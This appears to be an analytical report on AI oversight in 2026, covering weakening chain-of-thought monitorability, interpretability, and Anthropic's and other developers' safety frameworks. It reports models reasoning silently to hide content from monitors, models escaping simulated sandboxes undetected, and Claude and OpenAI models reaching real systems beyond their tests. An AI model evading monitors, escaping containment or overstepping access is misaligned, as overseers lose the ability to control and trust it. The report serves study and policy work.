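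Researchers have known for some time that this method might not last. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Saxe, Shlegeris and colleagues (2025), a group that included people from competing developers and AISI, recommended investing in the method but called it imperfect and possibly fragile. The outlook was fairly good in early 2026, when OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning contained and described this as good news for monitoring. In May, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map the ways oversight could get worse.

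AISI then tracked these trends in its tests of unreleased models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. Without writing down any reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the figure was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

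In another experiment, researchers told models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, the closed environments that restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs. It was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complex actions.

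These results measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI gives no figure for how often they do it in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful. But the argument that a model is incapable of hiding much from a monitor is now considerably weaker, so developers have to rely more on the argument that the model will behave as intended, which is harder to establish. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always do so.

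### Why this is happening

In a study at OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026) examined two abilities that make written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing anything down, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

The first ability improved as base models achieved lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so ordinary progress tends to make the problem worse. Some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, and training on text written by other models could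 increase a model's control over its reasoning.

OpenAI's earlier study found that this control declined with more post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. The newer results make that finding much less reassuring. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies, since a model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. That is a serious problem for OpenAI, because monitorability is a core part of its safety cases.

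draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity and wants every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models. This would be a cheap thing to require in a common standard. Outsiders could then see how much silent reasoning each improvement brings.

Preserving readable reasoning could burden a developer far more than running a filter. The developer might have to give up an architecture that makes its models better. If it did so alone, it would become less competitive, because its rivals could adopt that architecture immediately. A joint rule against particular designs would avoid this problem, but the companies would first have to agree on how to measure the loss of monitorability, and the available measures are still rough.

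*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models. It argues that OpenAI has no promising backup for monitoring this reasoning, and that the method will very probably become unable to do its present job within a year. That forecast is one commentator's judgement, but it is consistent with the direction of OpenAI's and AISI's measurements.

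### Looking inside the model

The most obvious backup is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. For years, Anthropic's team tried to explain a model completely by breaking it into understandable components and describing how they combine to produce behaviour. In principle, this could have given developers a much more direct way to check for hidden aims.

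Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now focuses on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model has proved difficult, while methods that translate its internal activity into text are working better. The team also changed its focus because models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Another reason is that Anthropic needs to investigate past misbehaviour, and investigators often want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

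Anthropic already uses monitors based on these translation methods, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. They could still be very useful alongside monitors that read text, because the two probably miss different things. The biological weapons filters improved for the same reason when Anthropic combined a probe with a classifier. But a better detector doesn't replace the complete explanation the team once hoped for, because it still misses some faults, and researchers would again have to estimate how many from the faults they already know about.

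### Where research is making progress

Some problems do respond to effort when researchers have something to measure. One of them is how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's answer. The measure is mutual information:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A | R)

H(A) is the uncertainty about the answer before reading the reasoning, and H(A | R) is the uncertainty afterwards. If the reasoning makes the answer much easier to predict, the difference is large and the model gets a higher reward. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular one.

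The researchers tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less readable for different reasons, and it improved monitoring in every case. It also improved the prediction of unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. These results give good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable. They don't establish that the method would work on a frontier model under commercial training, and reasoning can predict an answer well while leaving out some of the model's reasons for giving it.

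### Engineering problems and unsolved research problems

Reaching SL5 is mainly an engineering problem. It may take years and a great deal of money, but engineers can list the controls, build them and check each one. More money can speed up much of the work, and a company can schedule a new building or a chip order. The final test is imperfect because no friendly team can fully reproduce a state's best effort, and a successful theft might never be noticed. Specialists still broadly agree on what they are trying to build.

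Researchers have no comparable test for whether a highly capable model is safe to trust. They can fund more experiments, and some may produce such a test, but nobody can responsibly promise one by a certain year. If a developer announces that it will "solve alignment" by 2028, outsiders have no way to check whether it has kept that commitment.

Both kinds of problem can appear in the same incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration in another company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at AISI to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. A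 company can correct a network setting in an afternoon, but both alignment problems persisted after Anthropic had described them in reports on earlier models. Similarly, Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the industry locked down its systems quickly after the summer's incidents but has been slower to improve its ability to detect a loss of control.

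Anthropic's goals for 2026 had the same split. The company finished an automated system for finding jailbreaks ahead of schedule, but it retired its main alignment goal while it reconsidered which goals would be useful. The jailbreak system had a clear standard to meet, because it had to do at least as well as the outsiders Anthropic paid to find jailbreaks.

An industry standard can set deadlines for security controls, because an inspector can see whether a company has installed them. For alignment, it would do better to restrict what developers may do while no one can verify that their models are aligned. It could limit what those models can access, require independent teams to measure how often audits miss planted faults, and make companies report any loss of monitorability before release. These rules wouldn't prove that a model is safe, but companies could follow them now and auditors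 could check that they had.

Extra time is also easier to use well when people agree on what counts as success. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to work on new protections, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outside inspectors could check whether new security controls were in place by then, but the company would still largely have to judge for itself whether the model was aligned well enough to release.

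## One company's standard: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the longest-running test of whether a frontier developer can keep to a demanding safety standard on its own. In September 2023, the company promised not to go ahead with a dangerous model until it had adequate safeguards. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, without ever having had to stop because of it.

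### The promise of 2023

The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more dangerous models. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in some detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away. If a model was going to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment" and promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable.

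Anthropic expected the rule to influence its own staff first, since they would give more attention to a safeguard that could block a launch than to an optional one. It also hoped that other companies would write similar policies, and that a model crossing a threshold would give governments a reason to act. It already suspected that no company could manage the safeguards for the highest levels alone, and was counting on governments to be involved by the time models reached those levels.

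The promise also had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, describes how it became broader. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From the second version on, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation. This clause was in a footnote. Many people read the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault the company for not correcting them.

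### Looser rules and a first test

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024), Anthropic said it was keeping its core commitment, but the update removed much of the surrounding detail. Full rounds of testing could now be six months apart instead of three. Anthropic no longer had to spend a set share of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities, or leave a sixfold margin between a tested model and the threshold. It also replaced a list of specific ASL-3 controls with a description of what the controls had to achieve.

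One of the 2024 changes made the policy stricter by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Previously, the company only had to run tests chosen in advance. This rule later led it to apply safeguards to Claude Opus 4 when the evidence was unclear.

Anthropic also disclosed some lapses from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that none of this had created much risk, and that seems right. It responded by lengthening the interval between tests and no longer requiring the margin. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be worse than late ones, but they also showed how easily a company that writes its own rules can respond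 to a breach by changing the rule.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it was building models at the level below. The commitment would have required the company to work out where ASL-4 began before it released an ASL-3 model.

The first real test came two months later, when Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. In the same month, it narrowed the security half of the standard. The list of attackers the standard did not have to protect against had included only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic expanded it to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the company's reasons in its change log. Anthropic considered the main danger to be that large numbers of people would get an unguarded model, and it thought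 a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. It also thought few employees were capable of stealing the weights.

This is a reasonable argument about which danger was more likely, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave insiders out, because one successful theft could let everyone who obtained a copy use the model without the filters. Outsiders also can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the standard as it stood before that month.

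Even so, ASL-3 is the policy's clearest success. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers to comply with the standard and could implement the whole standard on its own at reasonable cost. The company knew years in advance roughly what it would need, assigned people to the problem, and had a working safeguard when a model first required one. Filtering later became cheaper because Anthropic improved the safeguard it had built to comply with the policy.

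### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite of February 2026. One was that the thresholds were much vaguer in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards anyway, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

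The same problem had appeared in AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which the old policy defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Anthropic was already publishing reports on sabotage by its models, so the public may have lost little information, but the company no longer had that obligation.

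Anthropic's second reason was that governments had been slow to act, with American politics turning toward competitiveness and growth. The third was that the higher levels might be impossible for one company to reach, and Anthropic quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible". The company could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy. Retreating openly was more honest than weakening the definition.

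Anthropic justifies the new policy by the collective action problem that the models of competition describe. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies will set the pace and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

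### Company plans and industry recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has revised the text four times since. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, as the current one on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

| Ability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
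|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and propose early-warning measures to policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably with security near SL4 |
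| Working with wide access to sensitive systems, where a misaligned model could do lasting damage | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating research, starting with AI research | Pursue security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment and test for jailbreaks | Security near SL4, and controls that even the chief executive can't bypass |

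The gap between the two columns widens as the models become more dangerous. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation. For automated research, most of its plan lists work it will do without setting a level of protection the work must reach, so the company could finish every item and still be unable to stop a state from stealing the model weights.

Anthropic also recommends that developers under a credible shared regime not have to secure their model weights against one another. The required security would therefore fall somewhat as more companies and countries joined, so an expensive standard would be more likely to last once it had several members.

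The table has no threshold for cyberattacks. The old policy didn't have a formal one either, but it listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for why Anthropic dropped that reference, or why it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The omission of cyberattacks looks worse now, because seven months later OpenAI placed a model at its highest cybersecurity threshold.

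### Risk Reports and outside review

Version 3 replaced part of the commitment it dropped with disclosure requirements. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already reported on. The report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models make its own contribution look small. When Williams and Freund reviewed the policy in March 2026, they knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions in such a structured way.

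At least 200 employees must receive the complete text, which means many people could object if the public version were misleading. In Version 3.0, Anthropic had promised the complete text to all staff with regular clearance. It limited access to a smaller group in July because some of the material had become too sensitive to share that widely.

The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the company's board, has been able to approve the choice of reviewers and request a review itself. The reviewers receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so a decision may come before their findings.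 Anthropic says it eventually wants to reverse that order.

Reviewers can still disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered. A review that late is far too slow to stop a release, though it is still useful for judging the company's reasoning.

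### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | Evidence needed | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
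| Competitors have strong safeguards | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall precautions, and delay until it does |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it reduces an important risk significantly more than Anthropic's own measure, and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

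These promises became much less hypothetical in November 2026. Anthropic counts the automated research threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI makes two years of progress in one and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if models normally improved ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

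The company revised this definition in April and again in July. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic reasons that progress might then continue steadily rather than accelerate out of control. But a company could come to depend heavily on AI systems to do its research and still be below the threshold.

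On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on current models. According to a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, that model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and together they imply that Anthropic expected to have a highly capable model soon.

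Neither promise to delay seems to apply, however. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it very difficult to show that no competitor will soon catch up. The promise to match careful competitors requires good evidence that all of them are careful, so it doesn't apply if even one is careless. The appendix therefore requires no delay in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. The company does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

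The promise about a single better safeguard is easier to trigger because it involves only one competitor, but it covers only measures that cost Anthropic about as much as they cost the competitor. An effective, inexpensive filter would fit, though a company might well copy one without the promise.

Williams and Freund point out that both the old policy and the new one depend on what competitors do, but with opposite defaults. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that it could relax if a rival was careless. It now begins with modest ones that it will raise if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when the evidence is poor, as Anthropic expects it often will be, because a company that didn't know what its rivals were doing had to keep its promise to pause under the old policy but can continue under the new one.

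Anthropic has extra duties when it judges the industry's overall risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by its own marginal risk. It must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve the decision. This makes it harder for executives to casually use reckless competitors as an excuse. But Anthropic decides whether the comparison played a major role, and nobody outside its governing bodies can refuse permission.

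### Which goals Anthropic met

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it failed to achieve it. Anthropic's *Previous goals* keeps the original wording, so outsiders can compare what the company planned with what happened:

| Goal | Original date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
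| Report internally on how data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Plan and price research under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met on 8 July |
| Build a prototype that verifies which model weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Assess alignment and check training data systematically | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired on 19 October |
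| Find jailbreaks at least as well as paid outsiders | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met five of the seven goals by the original date or within about a week of it. That is a good record, though the company set and graded the goals itself, and some required only a document or a start on a project. The jailbreak goal was more demanding. The company compared its automated system with the best submissions from human outsiders on eight questions for each of three generations of filters. The system did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the outsiders had taken weeks or months.

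Anthropic chose to delay the extreme security project and move staff to a broader effort to harden its systems, which it thought would do more good sooner. The alignment goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had planned to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the principles that Claude should follow. It stopped checking routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which is a sensible reason. But it met only part of the goal, and it retired the rest 18 days after the deadline without a replacement.

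Anthropic's most worrying target date is 1 July 2027, the deadline for its broad security effort. The Roadmap says that AI could automate or dramatically accelerate top-level research as soon as early 2027, and the company has since announced that it has met the threshold for automated AI research. Planning has helped Anthropic complete well-defined projects, but its security work is due at least several months after the danger it is meant to address.

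### The dispute over the dropped promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left about whether to release a model. He objected that the company promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He is largely right about releases. The remaining firm commitments are to keep existing protections, publish reports and follow certain procedures, and only the competitor clauses clearly require a delay.

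Criticism of Anthropic grew as it prepared to go public. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", citing its decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. Techkoll's Swedish news summary, *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, also attacked the company for racing toward AI that can build itself. Anthropic did drop the commitments, which gives people a good reason to trust its next promise less, but this alone doesn't make it more dangerous than a competitor that never promised to pause.

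Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He denies that it was a reaction to high risk from current models or to a sudden loss of hope in regulation. He thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He also says such commitments were always meant to lead to government action, with exits in case that failed, and were never a plan for companies to pause voluntarily. His account fits the escape clause but fits the policy's opening words poorly, because a reader who saw a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards would have expected Anthropic to stop.

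His point about distortion is stronger. If crossing a threshold leads to a pause, a company has an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed it. Anthropic's announcement in November is consistent with this, because the company declared that its most serious threshold had been met only after meeting it no longer meant a pause. But the announcement came in a prospectus, where a company has strong legal reasons to disclose important risks, so those reasons may explain it better than the new policy does.

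Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought governments would have believed a pause as a warning, because pausing would have hurt the company, while a report in which Anthropic admits high risk but defends a release will get much less attention. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. The company hadn't lowered any existing protection, and the new reports would reveal more about its internal models.

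Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have made firmer promises. It could have guaranteed a minimum budget or staff for its Roadmap goals, or required the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Neither would have required an open-ended pause. This weakens the company's case, because the collective action problem explains why it wouldn't promise to stop indefinitely, but not why it avoided less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames collective action should push harder for regulation than Anthropic then did.

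### Infeasible or too costly

Anthropic could always have kept the old promise, because stopping requires no new technology. But it doubted that it could do so and stay at the frontier. How far that doubt was justified depends on which safeguards it would have had to wait for.

SL5 is the best case for calling the requirements infeasible, since RAND says that nobody can currently reach it and that doing so will probably take help from national security agencies. But according to Williams and Freund, the next security standard in the old policy corresponded to SL4. Anthropic hasn't shown that SL4 is impossible, only declined to commit to it unilaterally. Anthropic's SL5 example is therefore a better reason to drop a promise about the distant future than to drop the next one.

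The likely length of a pause gives a better idea of the difficulty. Suppose the old promise still applied, and Anthropic had to finish its broad security effort before training anything more capable. The target date of 1 July is almost eight months after the 10 November announcement, and meeting it wouldn't necessarily bring the company to SL4. If competitors are only a few months behind, Anthropic would lose its lead during a pause that long, and probably much more. Keeping the old promise was feasible in this case, but it would have required a very large sacrifice from a company acting alone.

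Shorter delays are evidently feasible. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, though no security incident forced it to. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

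Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers two weeks absurdly inadequate. Even if six more generations of Claude followed the start of rapid self-improvement, as he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

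The competitor clauses don't seem to have required any of these delays. Anthropic is willing to accept delays of weeks when it can choose their timing and length, which is more than its critics might have predicted in February. The old promise was more demanding because the length of the wait depended on the state of the safeguards. A shared rule that also held competitors back could make an eight-month pause bearable, but it couldn't by itself produce the security that RAND says nobody yet knows how to provide.

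## Whether other developers followed, and how one company can press its peers

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy its policy. OpenAI published a trial framework about three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind became the third developer to adopt one in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis. The other nine companies on METR's 2025 list published theirs after the Seoul summit, where developers had promised to write them. The summit is the more direct cause for those nine, although Anthropic, OpenAI and METR had already developed the kind of framework that developers promised there.

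A framework is easy to write, so the contents of each one, and what companies did once their models became dangerous, are better evidence of whether Anthropic's example raised standards.

### How the frameworks compare

The table covers five developers. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their 2025 editions.

| Developer | Dangers with thresholds | What a model past a threshold needs | How other available systems count |
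|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival is careless |
| Google (April 2026) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research | An approved safety case before release, and a recommended security level | Weaker safeguards elsewhere lower the risk that Google assigns to its own release |
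| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack | No release at High, and a halt to development at Critical | A model is Critical only if it uniquely enables an attack |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, autonomy | Measures that reduce the harm, tested before release | Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, automated AI research | Safeguards that stop attackers from reliably drawing out the ability | Only help beyond public research and tools counts |

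The companies' lists of dangers are similar but not identical. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and into its other policies in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum found that every member covered at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

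The stage at which safeguards become compulsory matters more. OpenAI requires them during development once a model reaches the Critical threshold. Google requires deployment safeguards for external release and, under its AI research and misalignment thresholds, for high-risk internal use, but not for further development. This gap is significant because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests.

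Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its safety framework since May 2024. For weapons, cyberattack and manipulation risks, Google recommends SL2+, a level that combines RAND's SL2 with protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and SL4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost. A newsletter analysis of the latest version welcomes the new SL2+ standard but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

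xAI took a different approach in August 2025 and set numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests about dangerous subjects, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a test of honesty. Outsiders can check limits like these much more easily than Meta's example of "PhD level proficiency in biology". But a number can still be a poor standard, and a model that lies 49 percent of the time would have passed.

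None of the twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is from mainland China, although Zhipu AI signed the Seoul pledge. The closest Chinese counterpart comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests leading models for dangers such as self-replication and uncontrolled AI research, and proposes ways to reduce them. It shows that Chinese researchers take the same dangers seriously, but it doesn't commit DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Alibaba to anything.

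### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI writes that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

Several passages in the latest version of Google's safety framework take other developers' safeguards into account. Google states that some safeguards would reduce society's risk "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When it assesses misuse, it may consider whether similar public models have few safeguards, in which case "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept less than the recommended security if its protection matches what other developers give similar models.

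Google's wording is looser than OpenAI's. If a rival protected a dangerous model at SL2 when Google recommends SL3, Google could treat SL2 as adequate for its own similar model. Under OpenAI's rule, a company would have to stay above the rival's level and publicly disclose the change to its requirements. But Google doesn't list rivals' weaker safeguards as a factor in deciding whether a model capable of automating AI research is safe to deploy.

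If companies imitate each other, they can copy exceptions as well as safeguards. Anthropic added its clause about careless competitors in October 2024, and OpenAI published its own six months later. Both had the same commercial reason to want one, so OpenAI may not have needed Anthropic's example.

### Who strengthened biological safeguards in 2025

The best test of imitation is the months when several developers' models came close to helping novices make biological weapons:

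| Date in 2025 | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 16 April | OpenAI | Adds a monitor that blocks dangerous biological and chemical answers from o3 and o4-mini, which it places below High |
| 22 May | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology and applies the matching safeguards |
| 1 August | Google | Releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after it reaches an early warning level |
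| 20 August | xAI | Describes filters for biological and chemical weapons, six weeks after releasing Grok 4 |

Anthropic was the first to activate a full set of protections under its framework. OpenAI followed after eight weeks and Google after ten. Amazon reported that its best model of 2025, Nova Premier, was still below the company's thresholds. Microsoft relied mainly on OpenAI's models that year. Meta and the leading Chinese developers released open-weight models, so they couldn't rely on filters.

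Eight weeks is a short time to copy a safeguard, and OpenAI already had a monitor in April. Its July system also passed conversations about biology from a fast classifier to a slower, more thorough model, a design that Anthropic did not publish until January 2026. Anthropic may have learned the design from OpenAI, or both may have independently found the obvious way to save computing power.

The way the companies handled doubt is better evidence of imitation. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution. Google also acted before it had finished deciding whether its model had crossed the threshold, as Anthropic had with Opus 4. Their models' similar capabilities explain why all three companies faced the question that summer, but not why they all chose caution. Anthropic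 announced its decision in May, which may have made that choice easier for the others, though neither has confirmed this.

### Other reasons for companies to act

If developers reach similar abilities within a few months of each other and all have if-then rules, they will strengthen their safeguards at about the same time even if they ignore each other. This is the simplest explanation for the sequence in 2025.

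American state laws came too late to explain why other developers followed. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The European Union finished its code of practice in July 2025, so it could have influenced the later steps. Law has more clearly affected the documents published since then. For example, OpenAI designed a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements.

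Those laws also came partly from company practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine laws, bills, codes and proposals, including one that Anthropic wrote for legislators. Bills that went well beyond industry practice mostly failed, while milder ones that resembled it became law. A voluntary framework can therefore influence a reluctant competitor indirectly, by giving legislators a standard they know companies can meet. But companies' reluctance can also limit the law. New York and California both removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills before passing them.

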